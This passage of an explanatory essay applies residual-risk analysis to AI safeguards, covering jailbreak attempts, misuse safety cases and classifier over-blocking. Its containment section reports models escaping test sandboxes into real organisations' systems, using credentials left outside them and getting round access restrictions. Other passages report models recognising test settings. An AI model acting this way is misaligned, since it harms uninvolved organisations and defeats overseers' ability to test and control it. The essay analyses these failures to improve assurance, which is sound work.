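*In this hall, with loads up to 500 kilograms, the robot fails to stop for a standing or crouching person on at most 1 in 100 of the scanner's demands.*

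The developers allocate 0.001 of the permitted 0.01 to hidden equipment faults and the remaining 0.009 to all other failures. According to the formula at the start, a limit of 0.009 requires 332 clean tests.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sound equipment, the robot fails to stop on at most 0.9 per cent of demands | 332 clean tests in restaged scenes where the model missed someone | Dummies may reflect more laser light than dark workwear | Testers dress the dummies in the staff's own clothes |
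| Hidden faults disable the equipment on at most 0.1 per cent of demands | One such fault in 50 years, with monthly inspections | The failure rate comes from cleaner halls | Technicians inspect weekly until the hall has its own records |
| The robot never drives with more than 500 kilograms | A load sensor that blocks the drive | Someone may disconnect the sensor | The drive stays off without its signal |

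The yearly inspection from the earlier calculation would not be enough here, because it allows a PFD of 0.01 from hidden faults alone, which is the entire allowance. The case also needs to specify a date or an event, such as retraining the model, after which the 332 tests no longer count as evidence.

The main claim deliberately excludes workers lying on the floor. An earlier version might have covered "a person", until a reviewer objected that the beam passes over anyone lying down. Such an objection is called a defeater, and in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed method for writing safety cases, the developers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Here they can't refute it, so they narrow the claim. The risk to people on the floor then needs another safeguard or a decision to accept it.

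Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what people measured from what they want to conclude. The measurement is that 332 tests produced no failures. The desired conclusion, that fewer than 0.9 per cent of future demands will fail, follows only if the tests were representative and independent. Writing down this step gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that people providing assurance for AI systems may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. Developers do not understand in detail how a learned model works, so they rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these methods give very low confidence. Compared with everyday products, critical systems need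 failure rates that are orders of magnitude lower and confidence that is orders of magnitude higher, which developers cannot achieve by applying everyday methods with more effort.

They found that the company and national safety frameworks they examined did not mention strongly assured guards or several layers of defence. They compare the frameworks' reliance on adjusting the model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse. They recommend adding strongly assured guards, and analysing representative applications even when a general model has no fixed use.

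They prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability where both are available. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. For the robot, a motor that physically cannot exceed walking pace would be stronger evidence than thousands of tests of a software speed limit.

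Bloomfield and Rushby's other remedies are meant to counter confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their confidence and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. They also recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Assessors may accept a conclusion only if they cannot conceive of new information that would change their judgement. That standard seems attainable for a small monitor but hardly for a trained model. It also depends on the assessors' imagination, as hazard analysis does. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 themselves and give no comparison showing that it leads to better decisions about AI.

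Their most useful evidence comes from aviation, where they report that no accident of a modern aircraft resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not cover the hazard. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Similarly, 332 clean tests of the warehouse scanner would be little evidence of safety if nobody had asked what happens to a person on the floor.

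## Does the assessment hold for general-purpose models and deliberate attacks?

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the demands that happen to occur, so it stops describing a safeguard once somebody picks demands to defeat it. The robot's camera model, for example, misses crouching people. Workers crouch in the aisle for unrelated reasons, but a thief who knew about the weakness would crouch on purpose.

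Suppose testers send the shop's refund assistant 1,000 dishonest claims and a filter stops 990 of them, which gives a PFD of 0.01. A customer who tries one such claim at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting money. If the customer submits 100 different claims, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The customer can then reuse the wording that worked, and so can anyone who reads about it. The PFD for that wording is 1, even though the filter hasn't changed and the test was sound.

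The number of attempts depends on the safeguard too. A thief may skip a shop with strict checks or look for another way in, while a filter with a well-known gap attracts more attempts. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates the frequency of the initiating event separately from the PFD, but under deliberate attack the two rise and fall together. Misuse also does not require a malfunction. A model that writes harmful instructions on request is doing what its user wants, so the formula that Srivastava uses for losses caused by failures does not cover it.

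Some safeguards still hold up well. An assessor can rely on the payment server's daily limit almost as much against fraud as against honest mistakes, provided that nobody breaks into the server. A general-purpose model is harder to assess when its answer is itself dangerous, because no server can limit what a person does with the answer afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

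### Attempts, effort and severity

For misuse, the analyst can split the risk differently:

expected harm a year = attempts a year × probability that an attempt succeeds, given the safeguards and the effort × harm per success

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a model on this split. An attempt means that a novice, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The model uses one curve for how the chance of success grows with time spent and another for how long people persist before they give up. Safeguards act on the first curve by costing the attacker time. If a user can make r requests in r/Q days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

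p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and may have given up by then.

Here is an example with invented figures. There are 50 attempts a year, and the safeguards triple the time that everything takes.

| Person gives up after | Share of people | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a safeguarded assistant |
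|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 270 days | 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Successes a year | | 0.035 | 0.475 | 0.07 |

An attacker who persists for 90 days against the safeguards gets as far as a user of the unprotected assistant gets in 30. The unprotected assistant adds 0.44 successes a year to what would happen anyway, or about one every two years. The safeguarded one adds 0.035, or one in about 29 years. The safeguards therefore remove 92 per cent of the added risk, even though every attacker in the table can get past them with enough work. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of test requests might remove hardly any of that risk if attackers can easily look up a way past it.

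The number of attempts is probably the hardest figure to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propagandists. According to WDBO, the findings also included people who tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such reports leave out anyone the company failed to notice or the safeguards deterred.

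Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so their model leaves out part of the attacker's response. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that an analyst can make each one conservative, in this case by entering a higher number of attempts. That works for a steady stream of attempts, but less well if news of a successful trick attracts people who would not otherwise have tried, because the paper's simulation of a sudden collapse of the safeguards assumes that the news does not change how often people try.

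### What account limits, monitoring and fast repair contribute

Account limits delay an attacker. Suppose a service closes an account after five suspicious requests, and a new verified identity takes three days to obtain. A project that needs 100 such requests uses up 20 accounts, and the 19 replacements take 57 days. There is no delay if the project needs only five requests.

Monitoring makes each failed attempt risky for the attacker. The patient customer above had a 63 per cent chance of success within 100 tries because failures had no consequences. If an attacker instead needs exactly 100 tries to find a wording that works, and each of the 99 failures has a 5 per cent chance of getting the account closed, the chance of finding it before the first account is closed is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the attacker can't practise elsewhere, for instance on a similar model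 that nobody monitors.

Fast repair limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak does so for almost any request. If new universal jailbreaks appear at random about once a month, a working one exists roughly 3 per cent of the time when developers take a day to repair each, and well over half the time when they take a month.

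The hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its models every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market once their price falls to what a novice might pay. It also allows a month to correct a deployment if its estimated risk is rising towards the limit. In one simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough time. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example parameters. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days, where corrections would come too late.

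### How assessors get from a red team to a risk estimate

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recommends five steps for developers. First, they state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably also which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Second, they list the safeguards. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep some people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective. Third, they collect evidence on how well the safeguards work, which third parties should either gather or review. Fourth, they plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear. Fifth, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI favours letting outsiders criticise the justification for this decision and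 publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

These steps put the work in a sensible order, but they do not show how much risk a test result represents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red teams can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Since real attackers may put in far more effort than a red team, DeepMind gives its testers advantages, such as weaker settings or full knowledge of the safeguards, which make the test stricter by an unknown amount.

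The example safety case, written a month later by researchers at AISI, the research group Redwood Research and the training programme MATS, offers one way to close the gap:

| Part of the assessment | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Threat | Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole route to the harm |
| Safeguards | The developer lists refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and repairs |
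| Required effort | Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's) |
| Remaining risk | The developer combines the testers' curves of requests against hours, feeds them into the model above and compares the result with a limit |

Constant bans would leave testers little time to look for weaknesses, so the developer tells them when a ban would have happened and adds hours to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try. Testing continues after release.

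Measuring effort is better than counting blocked requests, but the conclusion still depends heavily on judgement. "Expert assessment" supports the claims that the requests are representative, that the parameters are conservative, and that no other route to the harm matters. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and think it is better than none. Their view seems fair if developers use the calculation to see which assumption matters most, but less fair if they quote the final figure on its own.

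Two of the supporting claims look weaker now than in 2025. The first is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This rested partly on the fact that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. This matters more for the model's own refusals than for a filter, which does not depend on whether the model is faking good behaviour. The second claim is that the safeguards will stay in place, because the developer has procedures and no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them. Anthropic's experience with its biological filters shows that a developer can remove safeguards by accident.

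### One developer's safeguards in figures

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions with different safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations have to apply for it. In the terms of AISI's principles, Fable relies more on system safeguards and Mythos more on access safeguards.

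Fable's filters are classifiers, models that label requests and answers as dangerous or safe. According to early Anthropic figures reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

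These figures are relative, so we cannot tell from them how many legitimate requests the filters still block. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. Cutting the blocks by 55 per cent would let through more than 27,000 additional harmless requests, but it could also let through all 100 dangerous ones with almost no effect on the total. A developer therefore has to measure both how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones are blocked, using a separate set of requests for each.

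Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, states that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". They caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less restricted model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that this model "rarely over-refused benign requests". The card separately describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while Anthropic works on its classifiers' false positives, so the classifiers could still often block requests that the model itself would not refuse. Neither card reports evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in the searching done so far.

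When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked therefore gets a weaker answer rather than none, much as a false alarm slows the robot without stopping it. This makes a cautious filter less disruptive to legitimate users, but the older model also receives the dangerous requests, so it has to be safe enough to answer them.

All of this assumes that the filter is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on 133 million chats from contractors who rated its models' answers. A Russian account, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), puts the number of contractors at about 50,000 and explains that one setting, meant only for staff, switched off both the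 blocking and the logging. This was a common-cause failure, because the logging was the means of noticing that the blocking was off.

Anthropic later had a model screen the chats. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and a close reading of 62 found no clear malicious use. The company concluded that it is now more likely to have other gaps it does not know about. The contractors had been vetted, so the expected harm from this traffic was presumably lower than from the public's.

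Even a small unprotected channel can account for most of the overall miss rate. If it carries 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the filter misses 0.1 per cent of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent. Ten times more red-teaming of the filter would barely change that figure.

### How developers conclude that the remaining risk is low

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and a risk report every three to six months. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The section also lists reasons the argument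 might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

This is residual-risk reasoning with words in place of numbers. Words avoid false precision when no good numbers exist, but they are hard to combine. Two readers could agree with every sentence and still arrive at very different residual risks. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to leave a fifth of cases unmitigated, which gives a residual risk of 0.0002. The other might take the same phrases to mean 1 in 20 and half of cases unmitigated, which gives 0.025, or 125 times as much.

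Anthropic does revise its ratings in response to evidence. It raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which its system card for Fable 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The gap in the filters also led it to revise its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it, because the best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The ratings in the February report could not account for the contractors' platforms, whose filters were off at the time, because the hazard analysis had not identified the platforms as a source of risk.

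OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Anthropic describes the framework as broadly similar to its own policy. The main difference is that OpenAI's procedure leads to a decision on whether the safeguards suffice for a given capability, while Anthropic's risk report also rates the risk that remains across its models. Neither approach requires a figure comparable to the robot's collisions per year.

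Most of these conclusions come from the companies themselves:

| Conclusion | Basis inside the company | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's | Anthropic's own assessment | AISI, the research organisation METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release |
| The filter gap led to no clear malicious use | Automated screening and a close reading of 62 chats | None in the published account |
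| AI does not yet speed up research enough to cross the threshold | Internal measurements | METR's tests agreed in September, but its later estimate was close to the threshold |

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 generate a review of the August report. The review described the report as mostly candid but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism. The review may well be useful, but it is not an outside review because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model.

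For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Outside access can lead to disagreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contrasts Anthropic's conclusion with a later METR estimate that AI speeds up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had used a sustained doubling as its threshold. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because METR's estimate refers to a different internal model. But an assessor who required the pessimistic end of a range to meet the limit, as Srivastava does for payment checks, could not safely conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

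Such access remains largely voluntary, though the EU Code of Practice asks signatories for outside evaluation. In December 2026, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for a law that would make independent testing mandatory and place evaluators inside the companies.

### When containment fails

Developers test dangerous capabilities inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a model from the outside world. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the disclosure and Anthropic's subsequent search of its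 own records.

Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that 141,006 test runs were reviewed and dates the earliest incidents to April. The rate is about one incident in 47,000 runs. With so few incidents, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. It also assumes that the runs were independent, but all three incidents involved the environment of one testing partner, so they may share a cause.

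The figure is not the sandbox's PFD, because in most runs the models may never have tried to get out. If they tried in 3,000 of the runs, containment failed on one demand in 1,000. If they tried in 30, it failed on one in ten. To calculate the PFD, an assessor would need the total number of attempts, including failed ones. Anthropic also did not notice the breaches when they happened, so monitoring failed as well as containment.

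Containment also differs from the robot's scanner because a capable model given a hard task may search for gaps in its sandbox, whereas a crouching worker does not search for gaps in the scanner's beam. The model then behaves like an adaptive attacker, even if nobody intends an attack, and a better model may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. Evidence that a sandbox contained last year's model is therefore no longer valid when the model changes. Sandboxes are also built from ordinary software, which can have flaws. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

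Developers can also try to make models less inclined to leave. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often the models used credentials or files placed outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

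The large drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent reduces the demands on the sandbox without making it stronger. It may also overstate the change in real use, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, in which models got round access restrictions and submitted a form on a real website. Some of these cases involved sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier breaches. Still, the number of known cases has grown as people have searched more carefully, so it is a poor basis for concluding that the failure rate is low.

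The incidents also show that safety testing carries its own residual risk, which in this case fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. The order of priority from machine safety largely applies here. A test machine with no physical connection to the internet is better protected than one whose software blocks the connection, so physical disconnection is preferable where the test allows it.

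### How much of the method carries over?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from the University of York's tradition of safety engineering and state that residual-risk analysis is feasible for frontier AI. Their example is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's training data covers these weapons and is too large for developers to remove all such knowledge. Developers therefore train the model on human ratings of its answers, which is only partly effective. They then add deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

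The example shows that developers can record hazards, measures and remaining risks in order, and name a person who answers for them. Such a record is worth making, and would have been a natural place to ask about the contractors' chats. But the example does not show that anyone can say how much risk is left. It has no figures, and both measures consist of training the same model, so one jailbreak might defeat both. The measures also have to work against people who want the harm to happen. Feakins and colleagues warn that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases apart, but their example does not consider what an attacker would do.

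They also suggest that the capability levels AI companies use may be a counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs). The likeness seems slight because a capability level, unlike a SIL, does not limit how often safeguards may fail. It describes how dangerous a model could be, and the company adds safeguards in response.

Their criticism of existing frontier safety cases is stronger. Many of these argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. The example safety case for misuse partly answers this objection, because testing continues while the assistant is in service. But it starts from a finished model, so earlier choices, such as leaving some dangerous material out of the training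 data, would count only by lowering the chance that misuse of the unprotected version succeeds.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, still try to estimate risk numerically. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, combines the likelihood and severity of many accident sequences into one estimate. It usually relies on records of past failures and on parts whose failure rates analysts can combine. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that advanced AI offers neither. Some of its behaviour has no precedent, and the system may discover ways of failing that analysts have not mapped. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

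The proposed method has assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They look for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace each hazard forward to its effects on society. A workbook collects the estimates in a report card. Recording assumptions would help in any case. When the Hugging Face incident showed that a sandbox can fail, an assessor with such a record could have looked up every estimate that depended on a sandbox holding.

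Using bands avoids false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst puts attempts at 10 to 100 a year, the chance of success at 0.0001 to 0.001, and the harm at 100 to 1,000 deaths. The expected toll lies between 0.1 and 100 deaths a year. If the limit were 1,000 deaths a year, this estimate would be enough to show that the safeguards suffice. If the limit were one, the analyst couldn't tell, and would need better evidence or a measure that takes the attacker's success out of the calculation, as the payment server's limit does for the shop.

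## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

An estimate of residual risk can settle a decision only if somebody has set a limit to compare it with. The warehouse's limit was one collision in 10,000 years, and nothing in the calculations showed where that figure came from. Engineers can estimate how often the robot will hit somebody. Whether people should accept that risk depends on who gets hurt, what anyone gains in return and what alternatives exist, and engineers have no special authority on those points.

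Separating the risk estimate from the decision to accept the risk also protects the estimate from bias. An analyst who has to get the robot approved may be tempted to assume that people get out of its way 99 times in 100 instead of nine times in ten, which makes the calculated risk ten times lower. If someone else decides on acceptance, the analyst can report the higher figure, and that person can accept the risk or pay for another safeguard.

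### Three grounds for setting a limit

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts the criteria that regulators use into three kinds:

| Criterion | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Everyone has a right to some level of protection, so nobody may face more than a maximum risk | Decisions may rest on unrealistic worst cases |
| Utility | The benefit of a safety measure has to justify its cost | There is no upper limit on the risk to any one person |
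| Technology | Everyone uses state-of-the-art controls | Furniture makers would need the clean rooms of medicine factories |

Britain's system combines all three. An activity is unacceptable above a certain level of risk, almost regardless of its benefits. Below a much lower level, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE usually asks for further measures only if reasonable ones are available. In between, the risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British case law deliberately favours safety by allowing a company to leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

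For the risk of death, HSE gives these figures as guidelines:

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Region |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The figures have a political origin. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, but thought the public had too little information to form an opinion.

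In practice, the upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is accepted. Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), about one worker in 13,000 died at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice first, whatever their risk estimate, and finds that this is enough in most cases. There may be no recognised good practice for a new kind of AI system, so more depends on the company's own analysis.

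HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the risk at the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, which ministers judged only just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. A developer who applied it to a general-purpose model would be claiming consent that the public gave to a different risk.

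Public concern can also outweigh a low statistical risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for providers of certain adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. Consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of children.

### Comparing with what exists, or with the benefit

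French railway engineers use a rule that a new system must be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. The reasoning is that society already lives with the existing risk, so nobody has to put a price on a life or justify a numerical risk limit. When HSE changes regulations, it similarly expects a new option to improve or at least maintain standards. But the French rule assumes that the old system was acceptable and that somebody has measured its risk. "Overall" also allows a new system to be worse for some people if it is better for others.

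Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a residual risk does not meet these criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefit outweighs the risk. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further and requires all risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

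Suppose software that flags strokes on brain scans speeds up treatment and so spares 30 in 10,000 patients a lasting disability, while its false alarms lead to serious complications in four of them. The benefit seems to outweigh the risk. But if a different threshold for flagging scans would cut the complications to two and still spare 30 patients, the manufacturer has to use it.

Weighing benefits against risks is easier to defend for a patient's scan than for a warehouse robot. Before the scan, each patient has a chance of benefit as well as a risk of harm, and can often refuse. In the warehouse, the owner gains from a faster robot, but the people on foot bear the risk.

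### Two rules, one robot

Suppose the warehouse wants to replace its forklifts with ten pallet robots. On average, the forklifts cause 0.001 deaths a year, 0.0008 among their ten drivers and 0.0002 among the 40 pickers, who collect goods on foot. At the corrected rate of 0.006 collisions a year each, the robots would cause 0.06 collisions a year, or 0.0005 deaths if one collision in 120 is fatal. The figures are invented and leave out other hazards.

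The robots halve the expected deaths, so they pass the comparison with the existing system.

The ten robots do not yet pass the ALARP test. A picker's yearly risk of death would be 0.0005 / 40, or 1 in 80,000, which is in the tolerable region, so the company has to look for further measures. The ultrasonic sensor near the floor would remove 90 per cent of the risk. Over ten years it would prevent 0.0045 deaths, worth £4,500 at HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million for preventing a death. If fitting the sensor to all ten robots costs £3,000, the company must fit it, even without counting the broken legs it would prevent. If it cost £100,000, or 22 times the benefit, the company could probably argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

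The rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. In another hall, a fenced conveyor moves the pallets, and each picker's risk is 1 in 5 million. Replacing the conveyor with robots that have better safeguards would raise that risk to 1 in 2 million. The new risk is broadly acceptable by HSE's figures, and it passes if no reasonable measure to reduce it remains, but the new system is worse than the old one.

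Both results are defensible. The comparison protects people from losing safety they already have, while ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) stops a company from settling for a poor standard because the previous one was worse. Whoever chooses the rule is therefore partly deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and should choose before seeing the risk estimate.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text of July 2026, requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. It covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and continues throughout the system's life. The measures come in an order much like that of Guide 51:

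1. Providers eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, they add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate.
3. They give information to the organisations that use the system, and training where appropriate.

After these measures, the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Both tests are necessary because small risks add up. If 20 separate hazards each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing a given person in a year, that person's total risk is about 1 in 50,000 a year.

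The provider makes the first judgement, because the duty to comply with Article 9 falls on it. The article does not specify who decides, define "acceptable" or mention benefits. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, providers also check their own systems for conformity. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products, and market surveillance authorities can intervene later.

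Article 9 concerns only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, it excludes from the test any risk that the provider cannot reduce at all, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the proposal's approach to acceptability unworkable and recommended amendments to add reasonableness, cost and benefit, more stakeholder involvement, and guidance from regulators. The final wording, "as far as technically feasible", is milder but still does not mention cost. A provider who omits a feasible but expensive design change would have a clearer defence under ALARP than under this text.

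### When the duties apply, and what the standard leaves open

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an amending regulation has postponed the high-risk duties so that standards and other support can be ready first. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gave the same dates in November.

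The standard meant to support Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* says the public enquiry closes at the end of July 2026. The German standards body held its own enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the publication date as 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first duties apply. Even then, following the standard will create a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

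Under CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), the provider evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must establish objective criteria for this, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two makers of recruitment software could both follow it and accept very different error rates.

The gap is reasonable because no single figure could suit a recruitment tool, an exam marker and a border control system. But the committee's choices affect how strict the criteria will be, so it matters who sits on it. The European Trade Union Confederation has contributed to the draft. A complainant told the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting remains "heavily unbalanced", and argued that the public should know whom the experts work for. That is one party's claim, not a finding. However, the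 European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November for more openness.

### Acceptance under the Code of Practice

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes a way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. Companies that sign it commit to defining in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable.

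Companies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable mainly by using risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Companies must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

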